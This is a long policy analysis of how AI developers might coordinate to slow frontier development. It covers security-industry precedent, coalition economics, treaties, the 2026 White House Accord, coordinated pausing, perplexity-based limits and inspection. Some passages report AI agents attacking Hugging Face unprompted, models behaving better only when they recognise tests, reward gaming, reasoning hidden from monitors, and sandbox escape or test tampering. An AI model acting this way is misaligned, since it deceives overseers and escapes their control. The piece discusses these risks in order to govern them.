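Anyone who has suffered harm, or has reason to believe that a company has broken the Code or is about to, can complain to ICoCA. ICoCA's *REGISTERING A COMPLAINT* lists 48 complaints since 2015 and 10 violations by members. In the year to October 2025, it received nine complaints against security companies and expelled nobody. Those companies work in 106 countries and territories, so the low number probably reflects how hard it is to complain as much as how well guards behave.

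ICoCA sometimes investigates on the ground. In December 2024 it visited the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania after UN experts alleged human rights abuses there. It found no evidence that the certified company guarding the mine had broken the Code, but it had no authority to investigate the police, who also worked at the site. Its finding about the company therefore did not show whether people near the mine were safe.

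### Buyers gave the Code its force

ICoCA says in *Clients of Private Security Companies* that its success relies on clients that make membership a condition of their contracts. The most important of these has been the US State Department, which hires companies to protect American diplomats. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the security sector, puts the 2013 budget for this protection programme at $2.3 billion.

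That year the State Department announced that bidders for the next round of contracts would have to belong to ICoCA if enough of the industry joined. The rule later covered subcontractors too, so a company could not pass the work to a non-member. According to ICoCA, four earlier contractors, including DynCorp, had not joined and did not win new contracts.

They may have lost for other reasons, because the department does not seem to have applied its rule strictly. Two companies that won contracts in the next round, Acuity and Sallyport, became certified members only in 2022, though ICoCA thinks they probably joined to meet the terms of those contracts. A buyer with $2.3 billion to spend could give companies a much stronger reason to join than a good reputation. Most buyers apply less pressure. ICoCA's *When The Abused Becomes The Abuser* (2023) found that clients choose security companies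 largely on cost.

Governments could use the same method on AI developers by buying only from members of a joint arrangement. This might work across borders, since a foreign developer that wanted the contracts would have to join. It would have less effect on developers that sell mainly to the public or to a rival government.

A government can also use its buying power to weaken safety commitments. In early 2026 the US military clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude, and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's models followed. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warned in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that punishing Anthropic while rewarding OpenAI for complying would teach every developer to give way. But Anthropic had some leverage too, because the military had come to depend on Claude. According to *Corporations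 Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the military went on using Claude to help choose targets in Iran after the ban because the model was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the dispute by calling on lawmakers to make such limits law. Such a law would bind the military and every company that sells to it, so a developer would no longer risk losing a contract to a less careful rival by being the only one to insist on the limits.

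## Must every developer join?

A law can bind every developer in one country. An arrangement may cover only some developers if joining is voluntary or if they answer to different governments. Economists have mostly studied such partial agreements among countries that share a pollution problem, because no world government can order those countries to cut their emissions.

### Barrett's test

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what agreements can achieve when no third party enforces them. In this approach, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), the test comes from research on price-fixing cartels, so economists applied it to companies before they applied it to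 countries.

Suppose there are six identical developers. When one of them holds back, all six gain 1, but the one holding back also loses 2.5. A developer acting alone would have a net loss of 1.5 from holding back, so it doesn't. Developers that join an agreement do whatever is best for the members as a group. If two join, the pair gains 2 and loses 2.5 each time a member holds back, so neither does. If three join, the group gains 3 and loses 2.5 each time, so all three hold back.

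| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 21 |

If one of three members leaves, the other two go back to racing and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, so nobody leaves. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get 1.5 instead of 3, so nobody joins. In an agreement of four, any member could get 3 instead of 1.5 by leaving, because the remaining three would still hold back. In an agreement of all six, a member could likewise get 5 instead of 3.5 by leaving. Three is the only stable size at which anyone holds back, and it produces half of the possible gain.

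Agreements attract more members when the possible gains from cooperation are smaller. If restraint cost 5.5, all six developers would stay in, but each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, the stable agreement would have just two members, although all six could have gained 4.5 each by joining.

Barrett's models of pollution have the same feature. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes one in which ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. Three of them sign an agreement, which raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12% of the way to the 200,000 that all ten could achieve together. Grabisch and colleagues' review of later work finds that stable agreements in such models typically have two or three members. Larger agreements are possible when countries differ, but mainly if some members contribute little. The Seoul commitments, which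 have many signatories, look a bit like these larger agreements.

But the result depends on the kind of danger. In the example, each developer's restraint helps even if the others don't hold back. In a weakest-link case, where restraint is worth 6 to everyone if all six developers hold back and nothing otherwise, a member that left would lose the whole benefit, so the agreement of six would be stable.

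### All six or none

An agreement can create the same incentive artificially. Suppose an agreement among the six developers takes effect only if all of them sign, a condition called a *minimum-participation clause*. A developer that refuses now gets 0, because nobody holds back, while one that signs can get 3.5. Signing is also safe, since the agreement doesn't bind a developer if any of the others refuses.

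Developers that would otherwise free ride may still accept a rule that limits their ability to do so. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation*, model countries that choose the threshold themselves, and find that they adopt a binding one, although it leaves some countries outside. In the six-developer example, every developer does better under the clause, because even the outsiders to a three-member agreement get only 3, which is less than everyone gets with the clause in place.

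If five developers have signed and the sixth still refuses, the five get nothing under the clause, but they could drop it, go ahead without the sixth, and get 2.5 each. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse to sign and collect 5. The others can reason the same way, and the agreement may shrink back to three developers. So the clause works only if everyone believes that the five would give up an agreement that would still benefit them. Holdouts in civil wars have a similar advantage when mediators keep offering them better terms.

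Laboratory experiments have found minimum-participation clauses highly effective when the best outcome requires everyone to join, but the record outside the laboratory is less encouraging. The emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, became binding only once enough countries had ratified it, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concludes that this condition did little to change what countries did. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one too, and dropped it when they refused. At Kyoto the Europeans offered a 15% cut in emissions if the others matched it, and ended up with 8%. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded more generous accounting rules as a condition of staying in. This concession kept them in the treaty but weakened it.

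The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did much better. Its members banned trade with non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals, and rich countries paid poor ones for the cost of complying. Members never had to carry out the threat, which was believable because the ban also protected them from losing business to outsiders. In the six-developer example, any penalty on outsiders above 1.5 would make joining the better choice once an agreement was in force. A fee for leaving could also hold members, and Grabisch and colleagues find that such a fee can enlarge a stable agreement. But it has no effect on a developer that never signs, and it may deter some from signing. Barrett also warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

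### Building up to an agreement of everyone

Developers could sign in stages, with two making an agreement, then joining with a third, and so on. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models such a process, in which players repeatedly make and end binding agreements and can combine smaller ones into larger ones. Everyone covered by an agreement must consent to making it, but in one version of the model a single member can end it.

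Heitzig proves that even in this version, an agreement that includes every player lasts if it ever forms. A player who would gain by ending the agreement could foresee that gain and would not have consented in the first place. A player tempted to free ride therefore refuses to sign, rather than signing and leaving later.

The full agreement is certain to form if there are only three players, if the players are impatient, or if what they could gain by arguing over the division is small compared with each one's share of the benefit. Otherwise, they might go on making and ending partial agreements forever, and Heitzig could neither prove nor rule out that this happens. Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient player loses little by holding out for a better share.

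This result does not contradict Barrett's, because the right to leave means something different in each model. In Heitzig's model, a member that leaves ends the agreement for everyone. In the six-developer example, leaving is attractive because the other members carry on with the agreement, a case Heitzig does not analyse. Heitzig's model also assumes that winners can compensate losers without limit, but OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to pay Google to slow down. Still, the model suggests that whoever drafts an agreement among AI developers could make leaving less tempting by giving members a right to end the whole agreement instead of a right to withdraw alone.

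### Which outsiders matter

Real developers are not identical, and the most important difference between outsiders is how close they are to the frontier. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader creates danger, the developer that is behind always races, while the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. (A pause does less good if the leader has already gone past what safety research can handle, since its existing models remain dangerous.)

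A simple formula shows how long a group of leading developers can slow down before an outsider catches them:

time until the outsider catches up = lead ÷ (outsider's speed − group's speed),

where the lead is in months of normal progress and a speed of 1 is the normal pace. With a lead of seven months, the group can stop completely for seven months, or run at half speed for 14. But if the outsider can manage only half its usual speed when it has nobody to follow, a complete stop can last 14 months, and running at half speed never uses up the lead.

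Seven months is close to current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months and the smallest at four. The article also cites a Stanford report that had the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Even a small difference in measured performance like this can take months to close.

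The outsider's speed may well depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. They can train their models on the answers of stronger American models (*distillation*), copy methods that others have already shown to work, buy the same training materials more cheaply, or steal secrets. All of this gets harder when the leaders have less new work to copy.

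An agreement that covers more countries gives safety research more time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. Whether a partial agreement is enough therefore depends on how much time safety research needs, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they think it has to cover every country. They expect the United States and China to be able to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI, or by using sanctions.

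Some developers outside an agreement matter more than their distance from the frontier suggests. Chinese developers publish many *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt, and La Opinión reports estimates that some Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than American equivalents. Once an open-weight model can help someone make a weapon, nobody can recall the copies. If such a model is released seven months after the leading developers reach that ability, the leaders' safeguards against misuse will have provided little beyond seven months to prepare defences. A slowdown could still reduce the danger of losing control of the strongest models, since an outsider months behind does not have them. The risk of misuse may depend more on whether an outsider publishes its model's weights than on whether it trains the model.

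### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that a slowdown would give Chinese companies time to improve their models and chips and win customers abroad, and that China might then also have the stronger military technology. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his view that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

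ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, possibly even without an agreement with China. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead, but by less than one might think, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took four times as much, a developer that gave up half its computing power would fall only half a step behind. Longer testing before release might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have to learn from older models. But delaying a release doesn't slow research inside the company.

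Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that America's real advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. Even if China's models became as good as America's, the United States could run far more AI researchers and experiments and move ahead again. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies could not. If five American companies each held an equal share of the country's computing power, each would have only about 1.8 times as much as all of China.

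The advantage also depends on chip export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling chips and using data centres in other countries. Anthropic competes with these developers, so its advice also serves its own business.

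A bigger lead makes it easier to pause, but it provides time for safety only if the leader is willing to let it shrink. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a reason why a country that is well ahead should be more willing to stop, provided that its rival stops too. In its model, the front-runner gains by joining a moratorium if

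(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L.

Winning is worth 1, s is the chance that racing ends without a catastrophe, C is the harm from a catastrophe, and W is how much worse it is to lose than to win. L is the front-runner's chance of losing if both sides act alike. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies the front-runner's odds of winning by e^B. The left side is what the front-runner risks by racing, and the right side is what it stands to gain.

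Suppose that racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and would double the front-runner's odds, and that W is 1. A front-runner with a 20% chance of losing should join a mutual halt if a catastrophe would be at least as bad for it as winning would be good. With a 40% chance of losing, it should join only if a catastrophe would be at least three times as bad as winning would be good. A mutual halt is therefore more attractive to a front-runner that is further ahead, which contradicts the argument that the United States cannot accept one because it is winning.

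The United States could also offer to slow down on the condition that China does too. Kumari describes Amodei's plan as starting with outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally global coordination. A conditional offer risks little, because a country can carry on as before if the other refuses. But the European climate offers were also conditional, and other countries declined them.

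### Conditional treaties and ways out

A halt can also be conditional on the level of risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which countries could keep developing AI until the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Auditors would examine any model above the threshold, as well as the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development. Countries would give up less at the start than under an immediate halt, so more of them might join. But they would have to accept in advance that someone else could decide to stop them.

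The threshold also determines who has to join. Scholefield and colleagues compare proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A high threshold covers only a few companies with huge data centres, and lowering it brings in many more. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so the threshold would have to fall over time and the number of developers that have to join could keep growing.

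Governments are more likely to join if they know how they could leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train a model, while some less advanced countries stay outside. In this treaty, members cannot switch off one another's chips, and a member that cheats loses little except its reputation. Finke found no criteria in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment for ending the treaty once it had served its purpose. Those treaties mostly deal with countries that want to leave before then.

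Finke recommends that the AI treaty run for five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race. If an extension required unanimous consent, one country that wanted to race could block it. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead if unanimity looked unlikely.

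A member could also withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind an outsider that obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the treaty while the outsider caught up. But a short notice period gives the remaining members little time to react if one of them uses an outsider as an excuse to start racing.

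Earlier treaties also differ in how one country's exit affects the others. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty stayed in force for everyone else. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, one country's notice ended the treaty for all members two years later, much as in Heitzig's model. The naval treaty held until Japan gave notice in 1934. Partly because of its relative success, Finke would omit any right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

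## What do joint arrangements among AI developers require, and what would make one hold?

Governments take years to negotiate treaties, and AI developers have begun making their own arrangements in the meantime. By December 2026 they had signed several shared texts, planned a standards body and proposed common limits on their models. None of the arrangements in force would make one developer stop because another's model had proved dangerous.

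| Arrangement | Whom it binds | To do what | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Member companies | Share safety information | Nobody outside | No known penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Run four layers of control | An auditor that each company hires | No penalty |
| Paris call, 2026 | Ten companies and six governments | Allow some outside testing, give early warnings, shut down failing systems | Unclear | Unclear |
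| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Follow common rules on testing and incident reports | Accredited auditors | Undecided |
| OpenAI's shared limits (proposed) | Developers that agree | Stay below each limit until safeguards are ready | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coordinated pausing (proposed) | Developers that join | Pause when any member's model fails a test | Members, a shared auditor or the state | Depends on the version |

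### What developers have signed so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members publish guidance on good practice, and in 2025 they agreed to tell one another about security weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps because a flaw in one company's model may well exist in the others. But each member still decides alone what to build and when.

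The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 asks more of its six signatories. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control inside each company:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
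- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for this work. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls, Reuters reported. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The auditors will start work before the standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, the six companies' auditors will apply different rules.

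Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding", though President Trump called it morally binding. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps White House anger, but no fine. The signatories also agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which is close to a definition of parallel commitments. Because the Accord sets no limit on speed, the developers in Gan's model race just as fast with it as without it.

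Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with eight other companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong, partly so that they can respond to new threats together. A duty to warn others is a step towards a joint arrangement, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

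### A standards body for the frontier

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a body that would write common standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI has said publicly that it wants common standards with other frontier developers. But the body is still only a plan, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

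Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade for the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. Without that oversight, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

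*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account. The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also accredit auditors, which could fix a weakness of the Accord, because a company that must choose from an approved list is less likely to find a lenient auditor.

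The founders have not decided whether the body should test models itself. A government centre already does some of this, but some people working on the plan think it lacks the resources to do enough. The founders also have not decided who can join. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, which would leave a serious gap in protection against misuse. They could be included later if their models reached a set level of capability.

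The plan exists partly because a stronger one failed. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李. Officials then told the other three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would help, because companies and politicians sometimes create institutions to answer public worry.

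### Calls to slow the whole field

These arrangements concern how carefully each company works, but the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026 wanted an international system that could slow development itself. The petition was not binding, but in September Amodei (2026) adopted its name and aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

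Two things persuaded Amodei that the time was needed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

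The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Musk suggested that developers test one another's models before release. Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. An agreement among the willing would therefore have covered four of the five American developers at or near the frontier, but not Meta, which had the money to keep racing.

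On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed proposal. Amodei wants Congress to limit the speed of AI development. According to Tech Trenches, every frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

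In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting capability instead. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system could slip out of human control if it became vastly more intelligent than people. Developers would agree on a series of limits, and no developer would pass one without first showing that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check that developers respect it, or set a consequence for breaking it.

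OpenAI's motive is partly competitive. The company said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). With a shared limit, a cautious company would no longer have to guess whether its rivals' standards were comparable.

The two designs would affect the leading developer differently. Suppose the leader reaches a capability limit six months before its nearest rival and needs four months to show that its safeguards work. If the rival can copy those safeguards, it passes the limit without waiting and ends up only two months behind. A leader that expected this would have a reason to keep its safety methods secret or break the agreement. Under a waiting period, every developer waits equally long after each new model, so the gaps between them stay roughly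 the same. That should make a waiting period easier for a leader to accept, though a company that trains models more often would wait more often.

Anthropic has also said that a credible pause would require several developers in several countries to stop together, and others to be able to verify that they had. It would need rules, agreed beforehand, on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. No arrangement in force meets any of these conditions. The Accord covers one country, and it has no trigger because it does not provide for a pause.

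### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed scheme for a joint pause is older than any of these proposals. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, tie the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. With three developers, A, B and C, it would work like this:

1. **Test.** All three test their models for dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon.
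2. **Failure and pause.** B's model fails, so B stops certain research and development. This could mean holding back the model, or also not training others like it.
3. **Notice.** A and C learn of the failure and pause their own related work.
4. **Repair.** The developers analyse the dangerous ability and put protections in place.
5. **Resumption.** Each restarts its paused work only after reaching an agreed safety threshold.

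B has less to fear from an honest test because its rivals stop too. A and C also have a reason to help B, since a quick repair may let all three restart. Under separate commitments, A and C would gain from B's delay and have no reason to share a safety technique that might end it.

Members would have to pause more often, however, because one developer's failure would require all of them to pause. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year. A developer that answered only for itself would have to pause in 10% of years, while a member would have to pause in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of them. Members would therefore be tempted to make the tests easier, and they might pressure a failing developer to retest until it passed.

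Much depends on who runs the tests. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers test and pause. In the second, developers agree among themselves to do both. In the third, a single auditor tests every member's models, and all agree to pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A shared auditor would remove the temptation for developers to test their own models leniently, much as INPO's inspectors apply one standard to every nuclear plant, but only the legal version would bind developers that don't want to join.

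The scheme also works better for some dangers than others. It is fairly clear what a test of help with biological weapons should cover, and a developer can fix a failure by adding protections. A pass mark for the speed at which AI improves itself is much harder to set, because the danger comes from the whole field's progress and no single model has to fail. For that, developers would need an agreed measure of progress.

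### The search for a common measure

OpenAI's suggestion is *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. If it gives the actual next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a text has three pieces and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower score, which developers measure at the end of pre-training, before reinforcement learning.

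Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other tests. It puts models from different companies on one scale, provided that everyone uses the same text and units. It also reflects improvements in methods, which a limit on computing power does not. One reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was that a lot of recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently, so a cap on computing power alone would miss it.

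Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November, although they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's scores on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan describes an arrangement in which each developer would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The developers would then share a rule, but their commitments would still be parallel unless someone checked every developer.

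Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is a capability index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
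|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but the first scored 130 and the second 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year under a fixed perplexity limit would still bring about six months' worth of progress, with a plausible range of four to nine months. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. Those companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning if pre-training were capped, so the real slowdown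 could be smaller.

Kaplan also objects that this shift could itself be dangerous, because a model that learns from badly designed rewards may learn to chase the score instead of doing what its developer wanted. In Anthropic's own tests, more pre-training seems to go with better behaviour. The company's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the larger ones may be behaving better only in tests.

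He also expects developers to game the measure. For example, a company could leave material out of pre-training to keep its score above the limit, then teach that material later.

OpenAI still has a reason to focus on pre-training. It wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kaplan concedes that a model with stronger pre-training can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to. He thinks separate monitoring models can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a restricted environment or tampering with a test, if they improve along with the models they watch.

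Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures:

- scores on capability tests after all training is finished
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors inside the company
- a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor

This describes the danger better, but it would be harder to turn into a rule that holds. Anyone can see whether 0.87 is below 0.89, whereas a developer that fails one of five measures and wants to continue can argue that the one it failed matters least. OpenAI itself accepts that shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The more judgement a rule needs, the more important it is that someone other than the developer makes that judgement.

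### What inspectors can see

Whoever judges also needs to know what the developers are doing. How much an outsider can see depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the rule limits | What outsiders can see | What takes access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Data centres, chip sales, electricity use | What the chips are doing |
| A training run | Very little | When it started, how large it is, what it is for |
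| The capability of an internal model | Nothing until the company publishes or releases something | Test results, and who uses the model for what |

Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because data centres are huge and few companies make advanced chips, but it is a worse guide than it used to be to which models are dangerous. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many took far fewer. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure to define a frontier model. An agreement that counted only single training runs above that size would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

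A run of that size is also easy to hide among other work, and an inspector monitoring electricity use would have little chance of noticing it. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with a million such chips could finish in three days, or use a tenth of them for a month while the rest served customers.

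Internal models are even harder to see. Kaplan's published figures include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Rivals could not have seen any of these scores until Anthropic chose to show them, about four months after the August model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay in noticing a rival's progress makes mutual restraint break down when the danger is moderate.

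Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise about pacing. They would work inside an AI company, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks, to check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could confirm when a training run began, which no outsider can do for Anthropic's delayed run. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

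Even a good evaluator would struggle with some questions. Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day rule, but the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more useful, so its purpose is partly a matter of opinion. An evaluator also sees only what happens at the company where it works. Checking a joint pause would require evaluators at every member company who ask the same questions on the same days and report to the same person or body. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them when it most wants privacy. A joint arrangement would therefore need to treat the loss of access as a breach, because the other members would have to assume one anyway.

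### An agreement or a law?

A law can require all this of companies that would refuse to sign an agreement. An agreement among developers who favour a slowdown cannot bind one who, like Zuckerberg, thinks it unnecessary, and the others know that he will be free to overtake them.

As of 4 December, Congress had three major proposals before it, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers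 liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, would protect the public from a dangerous product, but a company could still use an unapproved model internally to build a stronger one. Such internal use may matter most for the dangers that led Amodei to call for pacing.

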